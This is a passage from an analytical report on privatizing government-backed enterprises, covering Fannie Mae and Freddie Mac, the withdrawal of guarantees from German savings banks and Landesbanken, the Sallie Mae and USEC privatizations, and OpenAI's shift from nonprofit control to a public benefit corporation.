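In 2015 Frame and colleagues warned that the longer Congress delayed reform, the more likely it became that the companies would return to private ownership with only minor changes to their charters. A plan of this kind emerged in May 2025, when President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he was working on taking both companies public and that the government would keep its "implicit GUARANTEES".

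That combination resembles the arrangement before 2008. One difference is that a president has now announced the guarantee, though still without a law obliging the government to pay. Investors would remember that the government paid in 2008. The companies would start with a stronger regulator, and their capital rules would no longer be fixed in statute. The Furman Center article nonetheless argues that a return to private ownership could revive the old abuse of the subsidy.

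The FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, had made himself chairman of both companies' boards, and in November 2025 he said that they were looking at taking equity stakes in technology companies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have considerable bargaining power because lenders and their suppliers depend on them. Since Pulte was regulator, conservator and chairman, there was no independent supervisor to assess whether such stakes served the mortgage market.

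The listing never came close to happening. In June 2026 Trump named Pulte acting director of national intelligence in addition to his housing post, and analysts expected further delay (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). Trump said a listing was still under consideration (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). He also suggested that the two companies were worth $1 trillion together, which briefly sent Fannie Mae's shares up as much as 10.4%. An analyst at the investment bank KBW put their value at between $200 billion and $250 billion (The Real Deal, 2026, *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T*).

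The effort to privatize Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had failed by mid-November 2026, for reasons involving both Trump and Pulte, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026). The two companies were by then in their nineteenth year of conservatorship.

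## German public banks: what changed when the guarantee was withdrawn

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never lost their government backing, so we cannot tell from their history how they would have behaved without it. Germany, however, agreed in July 2001 to stop guaranteeing the debts of several hundred public banks. Economists could compare these banks before and after the change, and compare them in both periods with private and cooperative banks, which had never had the guarantee.

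### Public banks with a regional mission

Germany's public banks include local savings banks and much larger regional banks called Landesbanken. Towns and districts own the savings banks, which numbered about 450 in 2001 and had more than €1 trillion of assets in total. The law requires them to serve the "common good" of their area by giving households and local firms easy access to credit. Each keeps to its own territory, and most of their funding comes from customers' deposits.

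In 2001 Germany had eleven Landesbanken, which the states own together with the savings banks of each region. According to Euromoney's *Landesbanken look to a new life*, the states created them to handle the states' public finance business. By 2001 most were international wholesale and investment banks, and they raised much of their money by selling bonds. Li (2022) describes regional development as the mandate of both savings banks and Landesbanken, with profit a secondary aim.

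Germany's public banks share the GSEs' combination of a public mission, a commercial business and government-backed debt, though they are not hybrid enterprises in the strict sense because governments own them. Their guarantee was explicit and rested on two legal duties. The maintenance obligation required the owners to keep enough capital in a bank for it to do its work, and the guarantor's liability made them responsible for all its debts. DW's *German Banks Lose State Backing* (2005) reported that the guarantees gave the Landesbanken top credit ratings and very cheap borrowing.

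### The agreement to end the guarantees

In December 1999 German private banks complained to the European Commission, which polices government subsidies in the European Union. In January 2001 the European Commission (2001) told Germany that it considered the guarantees incompatible with Community law. The two sides then argued about timing. In July, Agence Europe's *European Banking Federation vigorously opposes ten year transition period for Landesbanken* (2001) reported that the federation wanted no transition at all and believed the Landesbanken were pressing for ten years. On 17 July the Commission and the German government settled on four. The European Commission's *EU Agree Plan Ending State Aid to Public Banks* (2002) set out the detailed terms:

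- The owners no longer had any obligation to give a bank money, and every bank had to be able to go insolvent.
- Debt that a bank had taken on by 18 July 2001 stayed guaranteed until it was repaid.
- Debt from the next four years, up to 18 July 2005, was guaranteed only if it fell due by the end of 2015.
- Debt taken on after that had no guarantee.

The agreement limited how long the new guaranteed debt could run, but not how much of it the banks could issue.

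Theory gives no clear prediction of how the banks would respond to losing the guarantee. Lenders who lose a guarantee have a reason to monitor the bank and charge for risk, which should make it more careful. But higher borrowing costs also reduce the bank's franchise value, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

### Savings banks became more careful

Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006, along with the yearly accounts of the banks' 87,702 business customers, mostly small and medium-sized firms. They measured each customer's credit risk with a Z-score, which combines five ratios from a firm's accounts, such as profit to assets. A higher score means the firm is less likely to fail.

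Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010) estimated that after 2001 the average customer's Z-score was 7.5% higher and the average loan 17.2% smaller, a cut of about €100,000. Customers also paid 0.46 percentage points more interest, although they were now safer borrowers. In a later draft of the study (2012), their estimates for risk and loan size were almost the same, but the estimated rise in interest was 0.88 points, so that figure is less certain.

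The savings banks that had lent to the weakest firms before 2001 changed most. Their customers' average score rose by 0.29, compared with 0.08 at the safer savings banks. One would expect this if the guarantee had encouraged the risky lending.

Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks, using a different score. It measures how far a bank's profits would have to fall, relative to their usual swings, before its capital ran out.

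| | Savings banks, 1995–2000 | Savings banks, 2001–2006 | Other banks, 1995–2000 | Other banks, 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from insolvency (logarithm; higher is safer) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Typical swing in yearly return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |

More than half of the savings banks' relative improvement came from the other banks getting worse. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which may have hurt some very large private banks in the comparison group more than it hurt the savings banks. The researchers could not test whether the two groups had followed parallel trends on these measures before 2001. However, the savings banks also improved in absolute terms, even as borrowers in general were getting weaker.

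The Commission's account shows that the guarantee was withdrawn through a negotiated settlement, which banks might have anticipated, although Gropp and colleagues call it a court ruling imposed from outside. Savings banks did gain market share in 1999 and 2000, perhaps because they were lending while the guarantee lasted. Leaving out 2000 and 2001 made little difference to the study's results.

There is some evidence that investors began to watch savings banks more closely. In the twelve weeks after the announcement, the extra interest they demanded on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it barely moved for other banks. The change was small, and the savings banks partly avoided the scrutiny by cutting market debt from about 36% to 32% of their funding and replacing it with capital and with deposits that were still insured.

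After the guarantees were withdrawn, the savings banks also did less for their mission, since the riskiest local firms lost access to credit. It is doubtful that this was a loss to the public. Gropp, Guettler and Saadi (2020) found in *Public Bank Guarantees and Allocative Efficiency* that under the guarantees unproductive firms had received larger loans and stayed in business too long. Fewer firms across the economy went bankrupt while the guarantees were in place, which a local politician might well have counted as a success.

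### Landesbanken lent to weaker firms

Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found the opposite at the Landesbanken. They examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all syndicated, meaning that several banks lent together. A Landesbank helped arrange about a quarter of the loans.

Before July 2001, companies that borrowed from Landesbanken were about as risky as those that borrowed elsewhere. Their Z-scores were 0.10 below the average for German companies, and those of other banks' borrowers were 0.24 below. After the announcement that the guarantee would be withdrawn, the scores of the Landesbanken's borrowers fell to 0.63 below average, while those of other banks' borrowers did not change. Other banks also raised their interest margins by about half a percentage point relative to the Landesbanken, so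 the Landesbanken were lending to weaker companies without charging them more.

To test whether losing the guarantee mattered, Fischer and colleagues ranked the Landesbanken by how far their credit ratings fell when it ended in 2005. Four dropped by four or more steps on the rating scale, and the others by two or three. The two groups had lent to similar companies before 2001. Afterwards, the borrowers of the banks with the larger downgrades scored 0.39 lower than those of the other Landesbanken and paid margins at least half a point lower. A public bank might reasonably lend to struggling firms in a recession, which would explain some of the new lending. But a recession does not easily explain the difference between the two groups, though the comparison rests on only eight banks. The new lending did not cause the downgrades, because the agencies' ratings of the banks' own financial strength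 hardly changed between 2001 and 2005.

The Landesbanken borrowed heavily while the guarantee still covered new debt, and their bond sales peaked in the first half of 2005, just before the deadline. Sachsen LB, the Landesbank of Saxony, issued 15.8 times as much debt in the four-year transition as in the two years before it, and BayernLB in Bavaria issued 14 times as much. Their yearly borrowing therefore rose about seven- or eightfold, compared with about fourfold at NordLB and HSH Nordbank, which expected smaller downgrades.

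### Why the two kinds of bank reacted differently

Fischer and colleagues explain the Landesbanken's behaviour by the order of events. The announcement immediately reduced the banks' expected future profits, but lenders had no reason to watch them until 2005. For example, suppose the hypothetical firm with 3 of equity and 97 of guaranteed debt has future profits worth 5 to its owners, and the announcement cuts this to 3.

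| What the owners expect, including future profits | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 8.62 | 8.06 |
| During the transition, with loans still guaranteed | 6.62 | 7.06 |
| After the guarantee ends | 6.62 | 2.62 |

The owners choose the safe project before the announcement and after the guarantee ends. They prefer the risky one only between those two points, when they have less to lose and can still borrow as if they were safe.

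The four-year transition alone cannot explain the difference between the studies, because the savings banks went through it too. They probably had less to lose from the end of the guarantee. Deposits supplied most of their money, and they kept their local territories, so their future profits depended less on cheap bonds. They also had fewer ways to gamble, because they did almost no business off their balance sheets. They became more careful before 2005, probably in part because their loans ran for four to five years on average, so a loan made in 2002 would still be outstanding when the guarantee ended.

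Not everyone agrees that the savings banks became safer. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that the Landesbanken passed their higher funding costs on to the savings banks, which then took more risk because their expected future profits had fallen. The disagreement may be partly about which banks are compared, since savings banks could have become safer on average while those tied to the weakest Landesbanken became riskier. Körner and Schnabel's result also supports the general point that a bank takes more risk when its expected future profits fall and its lenders are not monitoring it.

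### Mortgage securities and the rescues

The Landesbanken also invested in American mortgages and other assets through conduits, separate companies that buy long-term securities with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time, usually backed by a promise from the sponsoring bank. Sachsen LB set up a conduit called Ormond Quay in 2004. By July 2007 it held $11.4 billion of assets, mostly backed by home and commercial mortgages, with equity of only 0.3%. Sachsen LB had guaranteed all its short-term borrowing.

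At the end of 2006 the Landesbanken had €97 billion of exposure to such vehicles. Sachsen LB's share was €25 billion, or 37% of its total assets and more than seven times its equity. When investors stopped renewing their loans to the vehicles, the sponsoring banks had to provide the money.

Fischer and colleagues link the conduits to the cheap guaranteed bonds, but their evidence for this is weaker than their loan data. The Landesbanken's share of the world market for this short-term borrowing was already 6.0% in 2000, before the announcement, and rose to 8.4% in 2006. WestLB had the largest exposure in euros, although it expected one of the smaller downgrades. IKB, a German bank that was not a Landesbank, had exposure of more than 18 times its equity and was the first to need a rescue in 2007. The withdrawal of the guarantee probably led the Landesbanken to increase a risk they were already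 taking.

Governments began rescuing Landesbanken in 2007, two years after the guarantee formally ended. LBBW, the Landesbank of the state of Baden-Württemberg, took over Sachsen LB, and the states or the federal government guaranteed many of the bonds that Landesbanken issued during the crisis.

Part of the explanation is that the old guarantee still covered the debt that the banks had rushed to issue before July 2005, much of it until 2015. The owners were liable for that debt, so letting a Landesbank fail would not have spared them the cost. Because the banks had already borrowed so much, they needed less unguaranteed money after 2005, and new lenders had little influence over them. No law obliged governments to guarantee the new bonds, but the Landesbanken were large, still belonged to the states and were closely tied to the savings banks. The 2002 terms did not forbid a rescue, but required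 Germany to notify the Commission of any future support that contained state aid. In effect, the agreement had replaced an explicit guarantee with an implicit one, and the creditors who relied on it were right, as Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's creditors were in 2008.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transitions when they end guarantees. The Landesbanken's behaviour supports this, but no similar group of banks had a short transition to compare them with. A sudden end might have left banks that depended on bonds unable to replace their funding. Another way to limit the damage would have been to cap new guaranteed debt at the amount falling due, so that a bank could refinance but not expand.

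### How far the evidence carries

Banks are unusually sensitive to guarantees because they run almost entirely on borrowed money. Before 2001, the savings banks' capital was about 4% of their assets. A company that raises most of its money by selling shares has far less debt for a government to guarantee, and its shareholders lose their own money when a project fails. A bank can also change its risk within months by choosing different borrowers, while a manufacturer may need years to build a riskier factory. Researchers can measure a bank's risk from its borrowers' accounts, which makes risk easier to study in banking than in most other industries.

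Another difference is that the German banks were publicly owned. They had no private shareholders to collect the gains from a gamble, and Fischer and colleagues had to assume that managers cared about the bank's present and future profits. Private owners with limited liability would have had a stronger motive to gamble, so the German results may understate how much risk a privately owned company would take.

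The Landesbanken's rush to borrow is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere, because any company with a valuable guarantee that expires on a known date has a reason to use it while it lasts. An implicit guarantee has no expiry date, and neither study tests what a company does when investors gradually stop expecting a rescue.

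## Sallie Mae and USEC: two federal enterprises sold to shareholders

In 1996 the United States passed two laws to make federal enterprises fully private, whereas Germany withdrew its guarantee from banks that stayed in public ownership. Under one law, Sallie Mae (formally the Student Loan Marketing Association), a GSE that already had private shareholders, gave up its federal charter. The other allowed the sale of the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that enriched uranium for nuclear power plants. The sale also put a national-security task in private hands, because USEC was the only American buyer of uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. USEC is the closest precedent in this report for a safety duty that conflicts with a company's own sales.

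### Why Sallie Mae wanted to leave

Congress set up Sallie Mae in 1972 to buy government-insured student loans from banks, which gave the banks money to make new ones. Dillon (2007), in *Leading Lady*, a report for the think tank Education Sector, explains why this business was so safe. The government bore most of the risk of default, and Sallie Mae's income and borrowing costs both followed the Treasury bill rate, so it avoided the mismatch between the two that nearly ruined Fannie Mae around 1980. Its assets grew from $1.6 billion in 1979 to $28.6 billion in 1988.

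Its prospects worsened in 1993. Congress had just created a programme through which the government lent to students directly, and President Bill Clinton wanted it to cover every federal student loan. Banks play no part in direct lending, so nobody would need Sallie Mae to buy the loans. Sallie Mae also had to start paying a yearly fee on the student loans it held, which the U.S. Code sets at 0.30%. Dillon judges that the fee essentially wiped out the company's borrowing advantage as a GSE.

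Sallie Mae also faced the threat of tighter supervision. *Sallie Mae and Government Accountability Office have/had a generic relationship*, an entry in LittleSis' database of ties between organisations, recounts official reports on GSEs from the early 1990s. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, pointed out that Sallie Mae had no safety regulator and no capital requirement. The GAO wanted a single regulator for all GSEs, with closer monitoring of any that grew quickly or entered new activities. Sallie Mae replied that it did not want to run its business "for the regulators".

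Shareholders disagreed about how serious the company's problems were. The stock fell 34% in 1994, and Albert Lord, who led a group of dissident shareholders, blamed the managers. Lord doubted that the company needed to privatise at all. American Banker's *Dissident's Challenge to Sallie Mae Picking Up Steam* quoted an analyst who agreed, because a Republican president might end direct lending. Lord's group won control in 1997 and nevertheless carried out the privatisation, on its own terms. According to American Banker's *Dissidents Are Elected to Lead Sallie As Private Direct-to-Student*, Lord planned to cut the fee that Sallie Mae paid banks for their loans from about 2% to about 1% within five years.

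The consulting firm Federal Financial Analytics concluded that the fee on Sallie Mae prompted its privatisation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never had to pay a similar charge that Phaup proposed. A GSE that pays close to full price for its privileges has little reason to defend them, which may be why Sallie Mae gave up its charter while Fannie Mae fought to keep its own. But the fee and direct lending arrived together, so the effect of the fee alone cannot be determined from Sallie Mae's history.

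### The terms of the exit

The 1996 law let shareholders choose. If they approved a reorganisation by March 1998, the company could become private. Otherwise the government would liquidate it by 2013. They approved it in 1997, and a new holding company took over the staff and most of the business. The old GSE became its subsidiary and went on buying student loans during the transition. U.S. Code's *Reorganization of Student Loan Marketing Association through formation of Holding Company* sets out the main protections:

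- The GSE had to stop its ordinary loan purchases by the end of September 2007 and dissolve a year later. With narrow exceptions, it could not issue debt that fell due after that.
- It kept separate accounts, money and offices. It could not lend to its parent or guarantee the parent's debts, and the parent's creditors had no claim on its assets.
- It could pay dividends only while it met its capital requirement, and the parent had to make up any shortfall.
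- Before dissolving, it had to put enough cash or government bonds into a trust to repay all its remaining debt. The parent had to cover any gap.
- The parent had to tell investors and customers that the government did not stand behind it, until three years after the GSE had gone.

Existing bonds and those the GSE issued during the transition kept their legal status. The law also kept the GSE available as a lender of last resort and let the government ask it to keep buying loans if the market ran short of money.

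Privatization cost Sallie Mae little. The company paid $5 million for the right to keep using its name, and gave a public body in the District of Columbia warrants to buy shares equal to 1% of its stock at the 1996 price. American Banker's *Sallie Mae Points Way for GSEs' Overhaul*, a favourable opinion piece, describes this as partial compensation for local taxes that the company had never paid. The stock rose 1,900% between 1995 and 2007, and the warrants gave the public a claim on only a small fraction of that gain.

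Sallie Mae's GSE dissolved on 29 December 2004, almost four years ahead of schedule. Reason Foundation's *Sallie Mae Concludes Privatization* reports that the company refinanced more than $100 billion of the GSE's assets and set up a trust for the last $1.85 billion of bonds. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Successful Privatization of Sallie Mae* praised the result. Wayne Abernathy, the assistant secretary who signed the papers, had already ordered a study so that the Treasury could learn from the exit. Quinn, Stauffer and McQueen (2006), in *Lessons Learned From The Privatization of Sallie Mae*, also treat the privatization as a success. They worked in the office that had supervised the process, so theirs is an insider's history, but their description is fair on the narrow question of the old debt, because the trust covered the bonds and the government did not have to rescue anyone.

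The transition did distort competition. Like the Landesbanken, Sallie Mae could keep borrowing for years on its old terms. Because the government insured the loans it was buying, Sallie Mae had less chance to use this advantage for reckless lending and gained market share instead. Federal Financial Analytics recalls that its clients in the student-loan business had to "bid a hasty retreat" once Sallie Mae was free of its old rules but still had cheap GSE funding. Those clients were competitors with a grievance, but *Reducing government involvement in a market* (Stanton, 2008) reached a similar conclusion, that the scale and low costs the company had built up as a GSE drove its dominance afterwards.

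### What Sallie Mae did once it was free

Sallie Mae moved into every stage of student lending. It bought the lender Nellie Mae in 1999 and paid $770 million for most of USA Group, a nonprofit lending conglomerate, in 2000. It then acquired four debt-collection companies, some of which also pursued credit-card and mortgage debts. Its share of new federal student loans rose from 15% in 1999 to 27% in 2006, while the share of the government's direct programme fell from 32% to 23%, partly because Sallie Mae persuaded colleges to switch. Its new private loans, which carry higher interest rates and no federal insurance, grew from less than $2 billion in 2000 to more than $7 billion in 2006.

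Sallie Mae's purchase of USA Group created a conflict of interest. USA Group's largest operation was USA Funds, a guarantee agency that insured federal student loans and checked that lenders had properly tried to collect a debt before claiming repayment from the government. The law barred for-profit companies from owning guarantee agencies, so Sallie Mae left USA Funds out of the purchase and required it to hire Sallie Mae for its guarantee work. The Education Department's inspector general found in 2002 that this arrangement broke the law. The department let it continue in 2004, after USA Funds argued that Sallie Mae's lending and guarantee divisions were separate entities.

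In 2007 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, investigated the ties between lenders and college financial-aid offices. Sallie Mae settled by accepting a code of conduct and paying $2 million into a fund to educate students about financial aid. Dillon criticises the company but also credits it with helping millions of students pay for college. Sallie Mae argued that competition had brought borrowers lower fees and better service. This is partly true, but Dillon attributes some of those improvements to private lenders trying to match the government's direct loan programme.

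### Where the public purpose went

Sallie Mae was created to make sure that banks had money to lend to students. By the mid-1990s banks were eager to lend, so there was less need for a special company to do this. Funding for student loans became an urgent concern again in the financial crisis, when funding costs rose and many lenders left the business. LittleSis' *Student Loan Reform Act 1993* records that Congress temporarily put money into the market in 2008 and abolished the guaranteed-loan programme in 2010, partly because it paid private lenders more than their costs seemed to justify. Nearly all new federal lending then went through the direct-loan programme.

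Sallie Mae had proposed in 2009 that companies originate and service loans for the government in return for a fee. Congress instead gave the lending to the government, which uses contractors for billing and dealing with borrowers. In April 2014 Sallie Mae split in two, giving its shareholders a separate company, Navient. The public mission of student lending has continued without the company Congress created for it. Federal student loans now exceed $1.6 trillion, according to GAO, and five contractors service them.

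### A commercial buyer for Russian warheads

USEC's task began with an agreement that the United States and Russia signed in February 1993. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons until it was fit only for power stations. The United States would buy the result over 20 years for about $12 billion. The deal would remove material that thieves or other governments might obtain, and give Russia's struggling nuclear industry an income.

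The purchase was meant to pay for itself. The Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* explains that each government appointed an "executive agent" to carry out the agreement through commercial contracts. The American agent was USEC, which bought the diluted uranium and sold it to electricity companies. USEC also enriched uranium at two ageing plants in Kentucky and Ohio that it leased from the Energy Department. While the government owned USEC, any profit USEC gave up to speed up the agreement was the government's own money.

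In July 1998 the government sold USEC on the stock market for about $1.9 billion. The company remained the sole agent. It told GAO, as *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reports, that it recognised its national-security responsibilities, but that its priority as a private company was to stay profitable and maximise its value to shareholders.

### How the agreement could cost USEC money

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. According to GAO's figures, USEC paid Russia an average of about $85 per SWU between 1995 and October 2000. Suppose a utility pays USEC $95 for a unit. If the unit comes from Russia, USEC earns $10. If producing one more unit in its own plant would cost only $60, mostly for electricity, because USEC has to pay the rent and most of the staff anyway, that unit would earn $35. Selling a Russian unit instead of one of its own would therefore reduce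 USEC's profit by $25, even though the Russian unit makes money. If the market price falls to $80, USEC loses $5 on the Russian unit and still makes $20 on its own.

The $95, $80 and $60 are made up, but the market price did fall while the price in the Russian contract rose slowly with inflation. The Arms Control Association, a nonprofit advocacy group, wrote that USEC had to pay above-market rates. GAO found that USEC still sold the Russian enrichment for more, on average, than it paid. Both can be true because utilities buy much of their fuel under long contracts, and many of those dated from years when prices were higher. USEC was therefore probably earning less than it had expected but not yet losing money.

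A company in this position may not want to give up the role. If someone else imported the Russian uranium, USEC would face a large new competitor. As sole agent, it could influence how much arrived and when, so its best commercial outcome was to keep the role and import slowly. Falkenrath (1996) warned two years before the sale that USEC had conflicts of interest as the only American agent and a strong commercial interest in keeping the job.

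### Stiglitz's warning and the request for $200 million

Joseph Stiglitz, who later co-wrote the paper that put the risk from Fannie Mae near zero, chaired the White House's Council of Economic Advisers from 1995 to 1997. He argued that a private USEC would have a financial reason to keep Russian uranium out, even if bringing it in improved security. In *The 70th Anniversary of the Council of Economic Advisers*, Stiglitz recalls that the council blocked the sale for years, a "temporary victory" from which he draws lessons about incentives. The Treasury led the work on the sale and determined that it met the conditions Congress had set in the U.S. Code, including that it provide for the company's long-term viability.

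In November 1999, within eighteen months of the sale, USEC's chief executive, William Timbers, complained that the company should not have to "subsidize national security", as The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* reported. A letter on the company's behalf to John Podesta, the White House chief of staff, warned that its legal obligations to shareholders might force it to give up its national security role, which USEC wanted $200 million to continue.

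The government was not prepared for USEC to refuse. A 1998 executive order created an Enrichment Oversight Committee and required it to set procedures for appointing other agents. GAO found that the committee had no such procedures when USEC threatened to resign, and still had no plan a year later. Government Executive (2001) reported that officials could look for another company or give the job to the Energy Department, which would cost taxpayers billions.

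The Energy Department disputed USEC's figures and paid nothing, but in December 1999 USEC decided to stay in the role. This suggests the role was worth more to the company than it had admitted. It is also the best evidence that a government can resist an agent's threat to leave, although the government could not have known that USEC would stay.

### What the government paid

The government did spend other public money to keep the arrangement working. Russia was entitled to sell the natural uranium contained in its deliveries, which made up about a third of their value, but import limits and falling prices left it unable or unwilling to sell it, and it stopped shipments several times in protest. The government had made the problem worse by giving USEC large stocks of uranium as it prepared the company for sale. According to GAO, industry officials thought USEC's sales of this uranium might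 have added to the glut. In 1998 Congress set aside $325 million to pay Russia for two years of the uranium it could not sell, which the Arms Control Association described as a last-minute effort to save the deal.

In June 2000 USEC announced that it would close its Ohio plant the following year. The Energy Department then said it would spend $630 million, partly to keep the plant ready to restart if supplies failed. By then Russian material made up about half of USEC's sales, so a halt in deliveries would have left American utilities dependent on one old plant in Kentucky. USEC also hoped to replace its plants with modern centrifuges based on Energy Department technology, and by 2012 the department was paying most of the cost of the centrifuge research. These payments covered risks that the government could not safely leave with a weak private company, rather than reimbursing USEC for acting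 as agent.

### The case for USEC

Officials at the National Security Council, the State Department and the Energy Department told GAO that the company had carried out its duties satisfactorily, paying on time and accepting shipments promptly. The table summarizes the deliveries.

| Year | Weapons uranium due under the amended contract (tonnes) | Weapons uranium diluted (tonnes) | Average price USEC paid per SWU |
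|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $82.06 |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $82.12 |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $84.48 |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $85.25 |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $85.45 |
| 2000 (to October) | 30 for the full year | 27.9 | $86.53 |

Deliveries were about 19 tonnes behind by the end of 1999, but USEC caused little of the delay. Three of the five interruptions came from the dispute over natural uranium and one from a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia. The fifth involved faulty shipping cylinders that USEC had supplied. Russia had also diluted far more than the 50 tonnes the original contract required by then. But the two sides agreed on the faster schedule in 1995 and 1996, while the government still owned USEC, so the acceleration is weak evidence of how a private owner would have behaved.

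The Arms Control Association's *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* defended USEC by arguing that its interests supported the agreement. USEC had the customers, the stocks to cover interruptions and the money to finance $8 billion of purchases, and no other American company enriched uranium. Thomas Neff, the physicist who had first proposed the agreement, saw the same facts as a danger. His *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, also from the Arms Control Association, pointed out that USEC had started a trade case against its two European competitors. If USEC won, it would control American production, Russian supply and most of the remaining market.

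USEC and Russia later agreed on a price linked to the market, which removed much of the company's reason to object to the contract. The last shipment arrived in December 2013, completing the disposal of all 500 tonnes. Stiglitz and Neff were right about the incentive, since USEC tried to use its position to extract money, but they had less reason to fear that the agreement would collapse.

USEC stopped enriching uranium at its Kentucky plant in 2013. The plant dated from 1952 and used far more electricity than competitors' plants (Taxpayers for Common Sense 2013). USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014, about three months after the final Russian delivery, and emerged that September as Centrus Energy. In 2019 the Energy Department hired Centrus to build a small line of centrifuges in Ohio, so the government was still paying for American enrichment two decades after selling the business.

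### Missions that can lapse and missions that cannot

Congress could privatise Sallie Mae because others could do its job. Thousands of lenders made student loans, state agencies also bought them, and the government had begun to lend directly. If Sallie Mae had stopped buying loans, students would have noticed little in most years. The law still provided for a lender of last resort, and in 2008 the government could expand its own lending programme.

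No such substitute existed for USEC. Warhead uranium that nobody bought would have stayed in Russia, where it could be stolen. The government could not let the purchases stop, and the company's managers knew it. Selling the company therefore gave shareholders the profits from enrichment but left the government with the consequences of failure, much as the implicit guarantee had done at Fannie Mae. USEC's lenders had no promise of a rescue, and its shareholders lost nearly everything in the bankruptcy, but the government still had to back the mission.

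Better planning would have weakened USEC's bargaining position. GAO recommended a written plan for when and how the government would replace the company and how it would choose a successor. The Energy Department called GAO's recommendations reasonable. Critics in the Arms Control Association's journal wanted the government to take the responsibility back entirely. That would have required billions of public dollars upfront, though the government could have recovered much of the money by selling the fuel, as USEC did.

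## OpenAI: a nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation

Congress gave Fannie Mae, Sallie Mae and USEC their missions, whereas OpenAI's founders wrote its mission themselves. They set the organisation up as a tax-exempt charity and let investors in later. Because it began as a charity, state attorneys general still have a say in its mission.

### A charity takes on investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated goal was to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The nonprofit had no owners, and its directors chose their own successors. Musk left the board in 2018.

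Donations did not cover the research the directors wanted to do. In 2019, to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, they moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Under a cap of 100 times, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

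OpenAI warned investors that its mission took precedence over profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation." The nonprofit reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI.

### The failed dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude from press reports that the directors also worried about safety, because they thought Altman was commercialising products too quickly and telling them too little. For example, OpenAI had released ChatGPT without the board's knowledge. Personal tensions may have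 mattered too, so the case is not clear evidence of directors putting safety first.

Microsoft had by then committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no vote and learned of the dismissal only minutes beforehand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". The director's reading of the board's duty was defensible, given what OpenAI had told its investors.

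The employees forced the board to reverse the dismissal. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and on 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Many of the employees had a stake in the company's profits. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed the letter even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman returned two days later, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director who had dismissed him to stay on the board.

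The government withstood USEC's threat to quit in 1999, but OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position because most of what they controlled was the work of people who could leave within days.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares and no profit cap. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Investors wanted the change, and the Japanese group SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

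OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, to accept the plan. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025.

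Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compared the three structures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The early figures for the nonprofit's stake come from press reports.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors, approves safety decisions |
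| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The coalition called the outcome much better than the plan but worse than the 2019 structure. Both judgements are fair, because the attorneys general saved the nonprofit's control over safety, though the nonprofit no longer manages the business.

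### Who controls OpenAI now

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company when the recapitalisation closed, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them at any time. Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only with two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation, and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation then chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter think the other shareholders' removal power is weak, while Not For Private Gain warns that investors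 could use it against directors they think take the mission too seriously.

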